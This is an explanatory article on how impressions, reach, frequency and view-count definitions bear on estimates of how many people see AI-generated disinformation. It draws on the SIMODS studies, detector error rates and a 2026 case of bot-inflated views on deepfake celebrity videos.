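# Counting the People Reached by AI-Generated Persuasion and Disinformation, and Why Impression Counts Can Overstate Harm

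## Impressions, reach and frequency

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading content made or altered with artificial intelligence, such as a faked photograph or an invented news report. When the maker's intent is unknown, writers often call it "mis/disinformation" instead. AI persuasion is broader and covers any use of an AI system to change what people believe or do, whether the claims are true or false, in a public feed or a private conversation with a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses manipulation ranging from misleading content broadcast at scale to sycophancy and emotional exploitation.

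Reports of how far such content spreads usually count views. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 items, of which 22 had a million views or more while others had only a few thousand. The highest public view count, more than 11 million, was for an AI-generated picture on X that purported to show a political protest in Turkey. Those views could have come from 11 million people, or from far fewer people who each saw the picture several times. Advertisers have long had to distinguish between these cases because they pay for audiences, and most of their vocabulary for doing so also applies here.

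Suppose that a very small platform has five users, and that one fake video appears on their screens twelve times in three days.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | All three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Bilal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ewa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Showings** | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| **People with at least one showing** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

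An *impression*, or view, is one recorded showing of a piece of content, though platforms differ in what they record as one. The video has twelve. *Reach* is the number of distinct people with at least one impression, which is four because Ewa had none. *Average frequency* is impressions divided by reach, so 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The *frequency distribution* lists how many people had each number of impressions: one person had none, two had one, one had two and one had eight, so nobody had exactly the average of three.

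The first three quantities hang together in an identity:

impressions = reach × average frequency

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association of online media and advertising companies, calculates frequency by dividing impressions by reach in *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025). Any two of these quantities determine the third, but one alone doesn't determine the other two. The picture of the Turkish protest had about 11 million views, which could represent 11 million people at an average frequency of 1, 2.2 million at 5, or 550,000 at 20. Even a company that holds the logs directly observes only one of the three quantities. Google's *Cross-Media Reach* help page explains that Google observes total impressions and uses statistical methods to model the number of people reached.

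The identity does put a ceiling on reach. Everyone counted in reach has at least one impression, so reach cannot exceed the number of genuine impressions. The exception is a shared screen, where two people may watch what an ordinary counter records as one view. Google's *Unique Reach* page handles this by counting an impression for the second viewer too. If someone sees an advertisement on a phone, and then on a television with another person, that makes three impressions and two users. If someone sees it alone on a phone, a desktop computer and a tablet, that makes three impressions and one user.

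Average frequency doesn't show how unevenly the showings are spread. Ana accounts for eight of the twelve, but a second platform on which four people saw the video three times each would report the same impressions, reach and average frequency. Real audiences are uneven too. *Reach Measurement, Optimization and Frequency Capping In Targeted Online Advertising Under k-Anonymity* (2025) tested four ways of estimating reach on ten advertising campaigns, using data on groups of users instead of individuals. Frequency varied among members of the same group, and the crudest method, which counted every impression as a new person, overestimated reach. To measure repetition, advertisers use *effective reach*, the number of people who saw an ad at least a set number of times. In the small example, effective reach is two people at a minimum of two showings and one person at a minimum of three.

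### Reach of whom, and over how long

The standard definition of reach comes from the Media Rating Council, a US non-profit that audits audience measurement services. As the IAB restates it, reach is the number of unduplicated people or homes exposed at least once during a stated period, as a percentage of a stated population. "Unduplicated" means that each person or home counts once, however many showings it had. The Council's *Digital Audience-Based Measurement Standards* (2017) define reach for advertisements and also allow it to be given as a plain number of people. Its *Cross-Media Audience Measurement Standards (Phase I Video)* (2019) extended the definition to content in general, so it can be applied to a fake video that nobody paid to place. The Council still lists both standards as current.

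A reach figure has no meaning without the period it covers. The fake video reached two people on Monday, two on Tuesday and three on Wednesday, but only four different people over the three days. Adding the daily figures gives seven, more people than the platform has, and averaging them gives two and a third. The IAB's *Audience Reach Measurement Guidelines* (2013) do not allow a measurement company to present a weekly average of daily users as the week's unique users, and they allow the word "unique" only where the company has removed duplicates over the whole reporting period. Reach cannot fall as the period gets longer, so comparing one video's reach over a day with another's over a year will almost always favour the second.

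Percentage reach also depends on the population used as the base. Four people are 80 percent of the platform's five users but 10 percent of a village of forty. For American cross-media figures, the Council's 2019 standard requires the total US population as the base and also permits local and regional populations. The view totals for disinformation come with no base. Some items in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* targeted British audiences and others reached audiences worldwide, so the 11 million views of the Turkish picture cannot be converted into a share of the British or Turkish public without data on where the viewers were.

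Advertisers also use *gross rating points*, which equal impressions divided by population, times 100. Multiplying reach (as a percentage) by average frequency gives the same number. The fake video scores 12 ÷ 5 × 100 = 240 points, or 80 × 3. A score can exceed 100 because the points include repeat showings.

The 2017 standard has a worked example with invented data that shows how far points and people can come apart, although the Council did not design it for that purpose. A campaign runs in a population of 500. The data fill sixteen lines, two for each of eight advertisements (on desktop computers, one line per browser). Every line has 50 impressions, of which 25 are viewable, meaning that at least half of the advertisement was on screen for a second or two, and a unique audience of 20. The Council's formulas use only the viewable ones. There are 400 of those, or 80 gross rating points.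 To get reach, the Media Rating Council adds the sixteen audiences to 320 people, 64 percent of the population. The sum is right only if no one appears on two lines, which means that nobody saw both a display advertisement and a video, and nobody used both Internet Explorer and Safari. At the other extreme, the same twenty people could stand behind all sixteen lines. Reach would then be 4 percent and average frequency 20 instead of 1.25, and the campaign would still score 80 points. (The standard also contains a slip that could mislead anyone who starts from a whole number of people. It calls for multiplying reach times frequency by the population, where the formula needs division.)

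### From cookies to people

The table above lists people by name, but website and platform logs record identifiers. An identifier may cover only part of one person's activity, or the activity of several people. The IAB's 2013 guidelines distinguish machine-based counts (cookies, browsers, devices) from people-based counts (unique users), and compliance requires that machine-based counts not be presented as people-based ones. The 2025 paper adds households, and social platforms count accounts.

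The four viewers' devices and accounts show how the choice of unit changes the total. Ana watches on her phone with a private account and on her laptop with a work account. She uses two browsers on the laptop and deletes the cookies in one of them on Tuesday. Bilal and Chloe live together and share a tablet, where both watch under Bilal's account. Dev has one phone and one account.

| Unit | What one unit is | Count in the example |
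|---|---|---|
| Cookie | An identifier that a site stores in a browser to recognise it later | 6 |
| Browser | One browser on one device, however often its owner deletes cookies | 5 |
| Device | One phone, tablet or computer | 4 |
| Account | One login on the platform | 4 |
| Household | Everyone in one home | 3 |
| Person | One human being | 4 |

The device and account counts both equal the true reach of four, but only by coincidence. Both count Ana twice and count Bilal and Chloe as one person, so the two errors cancel. There is no reason to expect that in a large population. Which error is larger depends on how many people have several devices or logins and how many share one.

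Cookie counts overstate the number of people reached. Coey and Bailey (2016), two Facebook researchers, matched advertising cookies to Facebook logins and published the distribution of cookies per person for July 2015 in *People and Cookies*. Slightly over half of the people had more than one cookie within the month, and over 10 percent had more than ten. People with a single cookie were close to half of the population but accounted for only about 15 percent of the cookies. Those shares imply a little over three cookies per person, and *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) takes "at least 3" from the same research. At that rate, a million cookies would represent some 300,000 people. Browsers and privacy rules have changed a great deal since 2015, so this ratio should not be applied to a post from 2026.

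The excess is also uneven across users. In a field experiment on retargeted advertising, *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* found that people whose cookies were split between the treatment and control groups were more engaged and spent more than others. Counting cookies therefore overcounts the most active users the most, and these users probably also have the highest frequency.

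An account is closer to a person than a cookie is, and for social media it is usually the best unit available. It still has both of the faults in the example. The 2013 guidelines warn that one person may hold several registrations and that people on a shared computer may use each other's. The first problem is reflected in how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines reach. The marketing writer Jon Loomer reports that Meta now defines it as the number of "Accounts Center accounts" that saw an advertisement at least once. Someone who sees an advertisement on both Facebook and Instagram counts as one if the two profiles are linked, and as two if they are not. According to the trade outlet Social Media Today, Meta changed the label, which used to refer to people, but not the method of calculation.

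Household counts err the other way, since a home of five counts the same whether one teenager or everyone watched. They are common in television measurement, and the 2019 standard permits them beside person-level figures but does not allow mixing the two in one cross-media total.

### Cheap production and the view total

Generative AI has made it cheaper to produce each additional piece of content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes an assessment of foreign influence campaigns that describes the technology as a low-cost way to produce inauthentic content and increase its scale. Costs have kept falling since. *After One-Click Video* (2026) reports that a method spread in autumn 2026 in which a language model writes a program that draws an explainer video frame by frame, without a video-generation model. The paper's first author can make three to five such videos a day while personally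 checking each one. Platforms have published no figures for this kind of content, so its share of all views is unknown.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes how creators mass-produce synthetic items, hoping a few will go viral, and earn money from the views. Some channels in that study also had artificially inflated view counts, but even when every view is genuine, posting more items can raise total impressions without reaching anyone new. Suppose the maker of the fake video produces ten variants and the feed shows each one to Ana once. Impressions rise from 12 to 22 and average frequency from 3 to 5.5, while reach stays at four. Something like this can happen whenever one set of followers receives most of what an account posts. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* records more than 6 million views on X for one version of a faked picture of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein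 living in Israel. Adding the views of the other versions would increase that figure without showing how much their audiences overlap.

Higher volume can also reach new people. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that most niche content never used to exist because its audience was too small to pay for it, and that near-zero production costs remove this obstacle. By that argument, one of the ten variants might be the first to suit Ewa. In nearly one million LinkedIn posts, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found that users who increased their use of AI posted more and also got more engagement per post. But engagement is a count of reactions, so the increase could come from new readers or from the same followers reacting more often.

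If nine of the variants go to Ana and the tenth to Ewa, reach rises to five, which is everyone on the platform, and the view total is again 22.

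## Choosing the content, the population and the period

Researchers measuring the audience of the fake video must first decide whether its ten variants are ten items or one. They can measure the audience of a single file, every copy of that file, the false claim in all its versions, or everything that one influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway the public) posts. Each choice gives a different audience count for the same events.

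Suppose the small platform has grown to ten users. An operation posts the original video, in which a mayor appears to resign, and two other items. A stranger uploads a cropped copy of the video. A local user believes the claim and repeats it in a text post.

| Item | Posted by | Made with AI | Showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | Operation | Yes | Ana 8, Bilal 2, Chloe 1, Dev 1 |
| Cropped copy | Stranger | Yes | Bilal 1, Ewa 2 |
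| Typed post with the same claim | Local user | No | Chloe 1, Farid 1, Greta 3 |
| Fake photograph on another subject | Operation | Yes | Ana 2, Hugo 1 |
| Genuine recipes, to attract followers | Operation | No | Ana 4, Ines 2, Jonas 1 |

| Object | Impressions | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | 12 | 4 |
| The file and its copy | 15 | 5 |
| The claim in every version | 20 | 7 |
| Everything the operation posted | 22 | 7 |

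The claim and the operation each reached seven people, but only four people are in both groups. Ines and Jonas saw only recipes from the operation, so the operation's false content reached five people. Farid and Greta saw the claim only in the typed post, so the AI-made versions of the claim also reached five.

What to count depends on the question. A platform deciding whether to remove a post needs to know how many people saw the file and its copies. Someone asking how many people may now think the mayor resigned needs to know how many encountered the claim, whoever repeated it. The operation's total audience is useful for judging how large a following it has built, but it includes people who have seen nothing false.

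Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* describes a YouTube video with 61,700 views in which an AI avatar called Dr Isabela Navarro claims that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and posted only AI-generated videos of the same invented doctor, so its total audience was probably larger than the video's. The claim also fits the most common false health narrative in the study, that diet and folk remedies can treat major diseases. A count of that narrative's views would have to cover many channels and several languages. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about a third of repeated false claims appeared in more than one language.

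Counting only AI-made versions can leave out most of what circulates. X's Community Notes system lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted 66,135 pairs of notes and image posts. In 60.2 percent the image was genuine but the context was misleading, in 23.3 percent someone had edited the image, and in 16.3 percent AI had generated it. For video, the AI-generated share was 12.8 percent.

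### Deciding that something is AI-generated

Those percentages depend on someone, or some program, recognising AI-generated material. People look for visual errors, and they miss some. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, and three of the researchers examined a subsample of 500. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only when they found clear signs, and 177 posts qualified. Pairs of coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.69 on the main labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label from the platform. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from it.

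Counting the platforms' labels instead would miss far more. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war" and "flood" and found 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabrications that could pass as authentic. Only 14 had a label. They also uploaded 17 AI-generated files of their own across the platforms. Although 15 of the files contained machine-readable marks of their origin, the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, including 14 of 17 on Instagram and 7 of 17 on X. In the full dataset, 34 percent of Instagram posts and 5 percent of X posts carried an AI label. Some of that gap may reflect how well each platform labels AI content rather than how much it hosts.

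Automatic detectors can handle any volume, but their errors need correcting. If *p* is the true AI-generated share, *d* the proportion of AI images that the detector catches and *f* the proportion of genuine images that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

which gives *p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*). Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X. Gemma 3, the one that caught the most AI images, caught 70 percent of them and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the genuine ones. Its detection rate also fell from 82 percent in early 2023 to 62 percent in late 2025 as image generators improved, while false alarms across the systems stayed roughly constant. Suppose that a quarter of the images in some collection from late 2025 are AI-generated. The detector would flag 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.31, or about 39 percent. A researcher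 who corrected that figure with the detection rate from early 2023 would get (0.39 − 0.31) ÷ (0.82 − 0.31), or about 15 percent, and would miss two-fifths of the AI-generated images without knowing it.

AI-generated text is even harder to identify than AI-generated images, because it lacks visible flaws such as malformed hands. In *Beyond speculation* (2025), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran two detectors on social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The share flagged as machine-written rose from 0.93 percent in 2021 to 1.85 percent in 2023. Their rule flagged a post only when one detector rated it as certainly machine-written, and it caught half of the machine-written posts in a test set of social media texts. A looser method, based on the detectors' average scores, put the 2023 share between 1.5 and 15 percent. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an estimate that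 about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were machine-written.

These figures are all old for this subject. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate covers web pages rather than social media posts, and most AI-assisted text is not disinformation. Still, a study that checks only images and video now probably misses a good deal of AI-generated disinformation.

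### The second SIMODS study

SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically) is a European project that the non-profit Science Feedback runs with fact-checking organisations and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. Its second study, published in March 2026, covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The team collected posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The team had asked every platform for a random sample, but only LinkedIn supplied one.

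The collection contained about 3.3 million posts with some 18 billion views, mostly from October 2025. A language model removed irrelevant posts from random subsets of the collection, and the team then drew 500 posts for each platform and country, 12,000 in all.

The draw gave each post a chance proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. As a result, the share of sampled posts that are of a given kind estimates that kind's share of views. If ten posts have 1,000 views between them and the single false one has 910, then 10 percent of the posts are false but 91 percent of the views went to false content. A view-weighted sample estimates the 91 percent. The weighting matters because views are so concentrated in a small share of posts. On TikTok, the sample held about 2 percent of the posts in the collection and about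 a quarter of their views.

Professional fact-checkers then classified the posts. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of them, and the two agreed 85 percent of the time before they discussed the rest. *Prevalence*, in this study, is

false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

where "unverifiable" covers mainly opinion. For each false or misleading post, the fact-checkers also judged by eye whether it contained AI-generated images or video. The last column below multiplies prevalence by the AI-generated share.

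| Platform | Prevalence (95% interval) | AI-generated share of false or misleading posts | AI-generated and false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | None found | 0% |

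Of every 100 TikTok views in the sampled topics, about 25 went to false or misleading posts, and 24 percent of those 25 is 6. Multiplying the two shares doesn't require them to be independent, because the AI-generated share is already a share of the false posts, but any weakness in either share carries over to the result. The AI-generated shares on X and Facebook are probably too low, because the denominator includes text posts while the fact-checkers looked for AI only in pictures and video.

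The 6 percent also depends on which posts the denominator leaves out. The prevalence calculation excludes abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without an outright falsehood. Together with the false posts, these make up 43.2 percent of the relevant TikTok sample, and credible and unverifiable posts make up the other 56.8 percent. There is one false post for every three credible or unverifiable ones (25 to 75), so false posts are about 19 percent of the whole sample, and AI-generated false posts are about 4.5 percent instead of 6. The same calculation lowers the YouTube figure from 2.3 to about 1.9 percent. Neither denominator is wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who include members of the SIMODS team, define both a restricted and a total version, and prefer the restricted one because it compares misleading content with legitimate content on similar topics.

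The intervals in the table are too narrow because they account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords. Amarasinghe and colleagues accounted for keyword choice in data from the first SIMODS study, in spring 2025, by repeatedly resampling the keywords. The interval for TikTok widened from 17.9–22.6 percent to 14.8–26.9 percent. Keyword choice mattered more than annotator error on the three platforms for which they had keyword lists.

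Only 16.5 percent of the AI-generated false posts had a visible label from the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14 percent for TikTok, 1.8 for Facebook, 0.9 for YouTube and none elsewhere. It presents these as the rate on each platform, but the overall rate cannot be higher than every platform's rate. The figures add up to roughly 16.5, so they are almost certainly shares of all the AI-generated posts in the sample, and the rate within TikTok must be above 14 percent.

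Estimates of the AI-generated share of misinformation on X are hard to interpret without their denominators. SIMODS found 4.4 percent, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) found 7.3 percent among 82,076 posts with a Community Note that users had rated helpful, and Chrysidis and colleagues found 16.3 percent among images. These studies counted different kinds of posts over different periods. SIMODS took widely viewed posts in four European countries. Drolsbach and colleagues took posts in more than 50 languages from 2023 and 2024, with or without a picture. Chrysidis and colleagues took only posts whose notes mentioned an image, up to January 2026.

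### Prevalence is not reach

The share of views that go to AI-generated falsehoods can differ from the share of users who see them. Suppose that 100 people each watch 100 TikTok videos on the sampled topics in a month, and that 600 of those 10,000 views go to AI-generated falsehoods. Six people who saw nothing else on those topics could account for all 600, or all 100 people could have seen six each. Prevalence is 6 percent in both cases, but reach is 6 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second.

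The 6 percent applies only to the SIMODS sample, which contains posts on contested public topics, not everything that people watch. Both the language model and the fact-checkers discarded sport, celebrity gossip and other entertainment. If the sampled topics made up a tenth of viewing on TikTok (an invented figure) and the rest contained no AI-generated falsehoods, the share of all views would be 0.6 percent.

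Prevalence can also change when exposure to fakes does not. If views of news organisations' credible videos doubled, prevalence would fall, even though the same people had seen the same fakes the same number of times. This makes prevalence a poor substitute for a count of people, though it may well suit a regulator comparing the mix of content across platforms.

The AI-generated false posts in the study's sample had about 34 million views in total, 69 percent of them on TikTok and 23 percent on YouTube. This total covers only the sampled posts, not the platforms as a whole, and it counts views rather than viewers. The sample was designed to pick up heavily viewed posts, so the average number of views per post would exaggerate the audience of a typical one.

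### Which country, and which weeks

Reach is measured within a population, such as adults in France, but SIMODS could select only posts. On X and Instagram the team filtered by language, and on YouTube and TikTok it collected videos that people in the four countries could watch. X has no filter for Slovak, so the team used the Czech one and asked fact-checkers to discard posts irrelevant to Slovakia. The fact-checkers also discarded French posts about African politics and Spanish posts about South America. But a French video about vaccines stays in the sample, and its public view count can include viewers in Dakar and Montreal, who do not belong in a reach figure for France.

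Pooling countries also hides differences between them. TikTok's prevalence was about 39 percent in France and 17 percent in Spain, but 25 percent across all four countries.

The choice of accounts narrows the population further, because Meta's research tool gave the team only Facebook Pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and Instagram accounts with either 25,000 followers or a verified badge. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts on X came from accounts with fewer followers, on average, than other misleading posts. If the same is true on Facebook and Instagram, the thresholds removed relatively more of the AI-generated material, which partly explains the low shares for those platforms.

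The period needs two sets of dates, one for when posts appeared and one for when their views accumulated. For Facebook, Instagram and X, the SIMODS team took posts from October 2025 and updated the view counts at the end of the collection period. By then, a post from 1 October had had about a month to gather views, and one from the last days of the month only a few days. For TikTok and YouTube, the team also kept videos from as early as July, reasoning that YouTube videos stay in circulation longer. These totals don't measure views *during* October, which an estimate of monthly reach would need. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that in August 2026 the platforms were still recommending posts from earlier years. Other posts disappear. Four of the deepfakes in that audit were gone within about a month, so a later search would have missed them.

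Changes in method can also distort comparisons over time. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, the first SIMODS study, put prevalence at about 20 percent on TikTok and 8 percent on YouTube in March and April 2025. Both figures had risen significantly by October, while the other platforms held roughly steady. But TikTok and YouTube were also the only platforms that gave the team access to their data interfaces between the studies, which changed how it collected posts there. The rise may be real, but the two studies cannot show how much of it came from the new data source.

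### Viral posts and engagement

Another way to size up AI-generated disinformation is to ask whether it is unusually likely to go viral. Chrysidis and colleagues, whose paper dates from April 2026, add up the reposts, likes and replies of each post in their Community Notes dataset. A post is viral if its total is in the top 1 percent for that month among posts of the same kind, image or video. They then calculate

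virality share = the category's share of viral posts ÷ its share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as it is elsewhere. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25. Edited material scored 1.02 for images and 1.13 for videos. Genuine material with a misleading caption scored 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos.

AI-generated items are thus over-represented among the most viral posts, but they are not the majority. They make up 16.3 percent of the image entries, so a virality share of 1.56 implies that they are roughly a quarter of the viral ones, and genuine images with false captions are still more than half. This estimate is approximate because the 1.56 averages monthly ratios. The monthly values also fluctuate because the top 1 percent contains only about twenty image posts in an average month. Every post in the dataset had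 already drawn a note calling it misleading, so the finding compares kinds of flagged post on X, and AI-generated content in general may behave differently.

The definition of "viral" uses reactions, which are an even worse measure of the number of people reached than views are. Ana can add three to a post's total by liking it, reposting it and replying, while Bilal, who watches it twice without reacting, adds nothing. Most viewers, like Bilal, don't react. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had more than 168 billion impressions, 823 million likes and 115 million reposts, or about one like for every 200 impressions and one repost for every 1,500.

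That ratio varies with the content, so likes cannot reliably stand in for views. After adjusting for topic, account size and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts got 12 percent more impressions than other misleading posts and 19 percent more likes. Likes would therefore exaggerate their advantage in exposure. Chrysidis and colleagues likewise found that engagement with AI-generated posts leaned more toward likes, relative to replies and reposts, than engagement with miscaptioned posts did. The distortion can be large. On X, according to the second SIMODS study, accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods got about ten times as many interactions per post and follower as credible accounts, but only about five times as many views.

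## What a recorded view is, and which views are fake

Views are a better guide to exposure than likes, but each platform sets its own definition of a view, and the public counters don't show how many views came from people.

### What each platform counts

According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, whether in the feed, in search results or on a profile. Authors add views by looking at their own posts, and someone who opens a post on the web and then on a phone adds two. Views of posts embedded in other websites don't count, so the total leaves out people who see a fake embedded on a news site. X's developer documentation defines an impression as an appearance on a user's screen and sets no minimum time. X tells users that view counts show the "reach" of a post, but because repeat views count, the figure measures impressions.

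Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame in every format (YouTube, 2026). A video that starts by itself on the home page now adds a view, and so does one that starts because the cursor is resting on its thumbnail. A thumbnail that never plays adds nothing. Google announced the same approach for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in March 2025, with every start or replay counting. YouTube still reports the older, stricter count as "engaged views", which require a click or watching past the first few seconds. The new rule does not apply to earlier views, so the total for a video posted in July 2026 mixes two definitions and may have grown faster in late August with no change in the video's audience.

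In August 2024, Instagram began counting one view each time an item starts to play or appears on a screen, as Tubefilter's *Views, views, views* (2024) reported. Facebook followed that November. Someone who looked at a photo three times in a day used to produce one impression on Facebook, but produces three views under the rule in Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024). The basic view count in Meta's *Instagram Media Insights* covers only unpaid views on Instagram, while a separate total for the same item adds views from advertising and Facebook.

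The plainest description of how TikTok counts views comes from a marketing blog, Graphed's *What Does Post Views Mean on TikTok Analytics?*, not from TikTok itself. According to Graphed, TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts and another each time it loops, so one person who lets a clip play five times produces five views.

Suppose Ana scrolls through all five services, and each shows her the fake video of the mayor, or a still picture of the mayor, for half a second.

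| | Video starts playing | Still picture | Who gets an estimate of distinct viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | The account that posted, for video playback only |
| YouTube | 1 | 0 (a thumbnail) | The channel |
| TikTok | 1 | Not specified | Brands, in TikTok One reports |
| Facebook | 1 | 1 | People with analysis rights on the Page |
| Instagram | 1 | 1 | The account |
| Viewable advertising impression | 0 | 0 | |

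The last row is the Media Rating Council's threshold for advertisements. A display advertisement is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, and a video needs two continuous seconds. Ana's half second falls short of both. Applying this threshold to disinformation would remove many views from people who scrolled past. It might also remove some real exposure, since a picture with a four-word false caption can take less than a second to read.

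### Who can see reach

Platforms that estimate reach mostly show it to the people who run the account. YouTube's *Understand your unique viewers data* describes an estimate that accounts for people who use several devices and devices that several people share. Channel owners can see it in YouTube Studio for periods of up to 90 days. Meta's *Page Insights* gives approximate numbers of unique viewers for a Facebook Page and for each post. Instagram estimates how many unique users saw an account's own posts. TikTok includes unique viewers in its reports on TikTok One projects, which are campaigns that brands run with creators. An influence operation can see the estimated reach of its own videos on some of these services, while the researchers studying it see only views.

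One public exception is Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which covers popular Facebook posts and, according to its guide, uses both views and viewers. Its definition of a view includes a size threshold, which the Page metrics lack. The Page metrics also include a count of people who were served a post in their Facebook feed, whether or not it appeared on their screen, so that count measures only potential exposure. Anyone comparing two Facebook figures has to check which count each one uses.

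Dividing views by unique viewers can give the wrong average frequency. For Shorts, YouTube estimates unique viewers from engaged views, but the public counter includes every start. If 1,000 people each come across a Short once and 600 swipe it away immediately, the counter shows 1,000 views and YouTube Studio shows about 400 unique viewers. The average frequency comes out as 2.5, although nobody saw the video twice.

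### Invalid traffic

Advertisers care about fake views because they pay for them. They use the term *invalid traffic* for recorded views that do not come from a person watching. The Media Rating Council divides invalid traffic into two kinds by how hard it is to detect.

*General* invalid traffic is easy to identify. It includes search engine crawlers, which identify themselves, and requests from data centres, which rarely come from people watching videos. Measurement services remove it using lists of known crawlers and addresses and simple rules, such as a limit on how many views to count from one browser in a minute. The Council requires this filtering from every service it accredits.

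*Sophisticated* invalid traffic imitates people. If malware on Ana's laptop opens the mayor video at three in the afternoon and scrolls a little, the log records a real household, an ordinary browser and a normal hour, so no list will catch it. Measurers have to combine many signals, look for patterns across devices, such as hundreds of browsers visiting the same pages in the same order, and have analysts investigate doubtful cases. The Council requires this second layer for audience figures such as reach. Accredited companies do not publish the details of these methods because that would help people who make bots.

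The Council's accreditation covers advertising measurement but not the public view count on an unpaid post, so outsiders have to rely on the platform's own filtering of that count. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* describes this filtering in general terms. YouTube's systems check whether playbacks are legitimate and discard low-quality ones, such as the same video running in several tabs. The count may slow, freeze or change during these checks. The trade outlet PPC Land notes that under the August 2026 rule a person, not an automated process, still has to start the playback, but calls filtration the part that YouTube describes least precisely.

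Fake engagement is easy to buy. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, repeatedly buys some to see how platforms respond. In a test across seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts that the researchers identified, the highest rate in the centre's tests so far. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X added a "liveness" check in October 2026 to test whether a person is behind a suspect profile. The check can only help with profiles that X already suspects.

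### The fake celebrity videos of autumn 2026

In early September 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections on 3 November, AI-fabricated clips of actors and musicians attacking Democrats began to appear on X. The fakes depicted celebrities including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, and scores of other clips made false allegations against Democratic candidates, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

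The research behind the story comes at least partly from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. It gave details of 16 videos to the news site The Insider. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported that at least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September carried two videos each, all with the CNN logo. Antibot4Navalny attributes the posts to a network it calls Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll, because the bots hide behind one another. The network runs large numbers of fake profiles and posts identical content on several platforms at the same time.

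On 16 October, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts on their posts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises the article and reports that the posts gathered tens or hundreds of thousands of views but almost no likes or reposts. Some reached as many as 200,000 views in the first hour, and then the count stopped completely.

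The published case for fakery rests on the shape of the curve and the missing reactions. A famous account can get 200,000 views an hour, about 55 a second, from real followers. But a real audience normally thins out over hours or days as latecomers arrive, so a count that stops abruptly looks more like a completed order of purchased views. The lack of reactions also suggests fakery. At the rates in Drolsbach and colleagues' dataset of misleading X posts, 200,000 views would come with about 1,000 likes and 130 reposts. Those posts are an imperfect comparison because they had attracted enough attention for users to write notes on them, but the gap between 1,000 likes and almost none is too large for that to explain.

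X could settle the matter because its view counts cover only logged-in users. If the counter works as X describes, each of the 200,000 views came from an account. Repeat views also count, so 1,000 bots could have produced that total by loading a post 200 times each. Outsiders can't see the accounts or the repeat views, and nobody has published the size of the bot network behind them.

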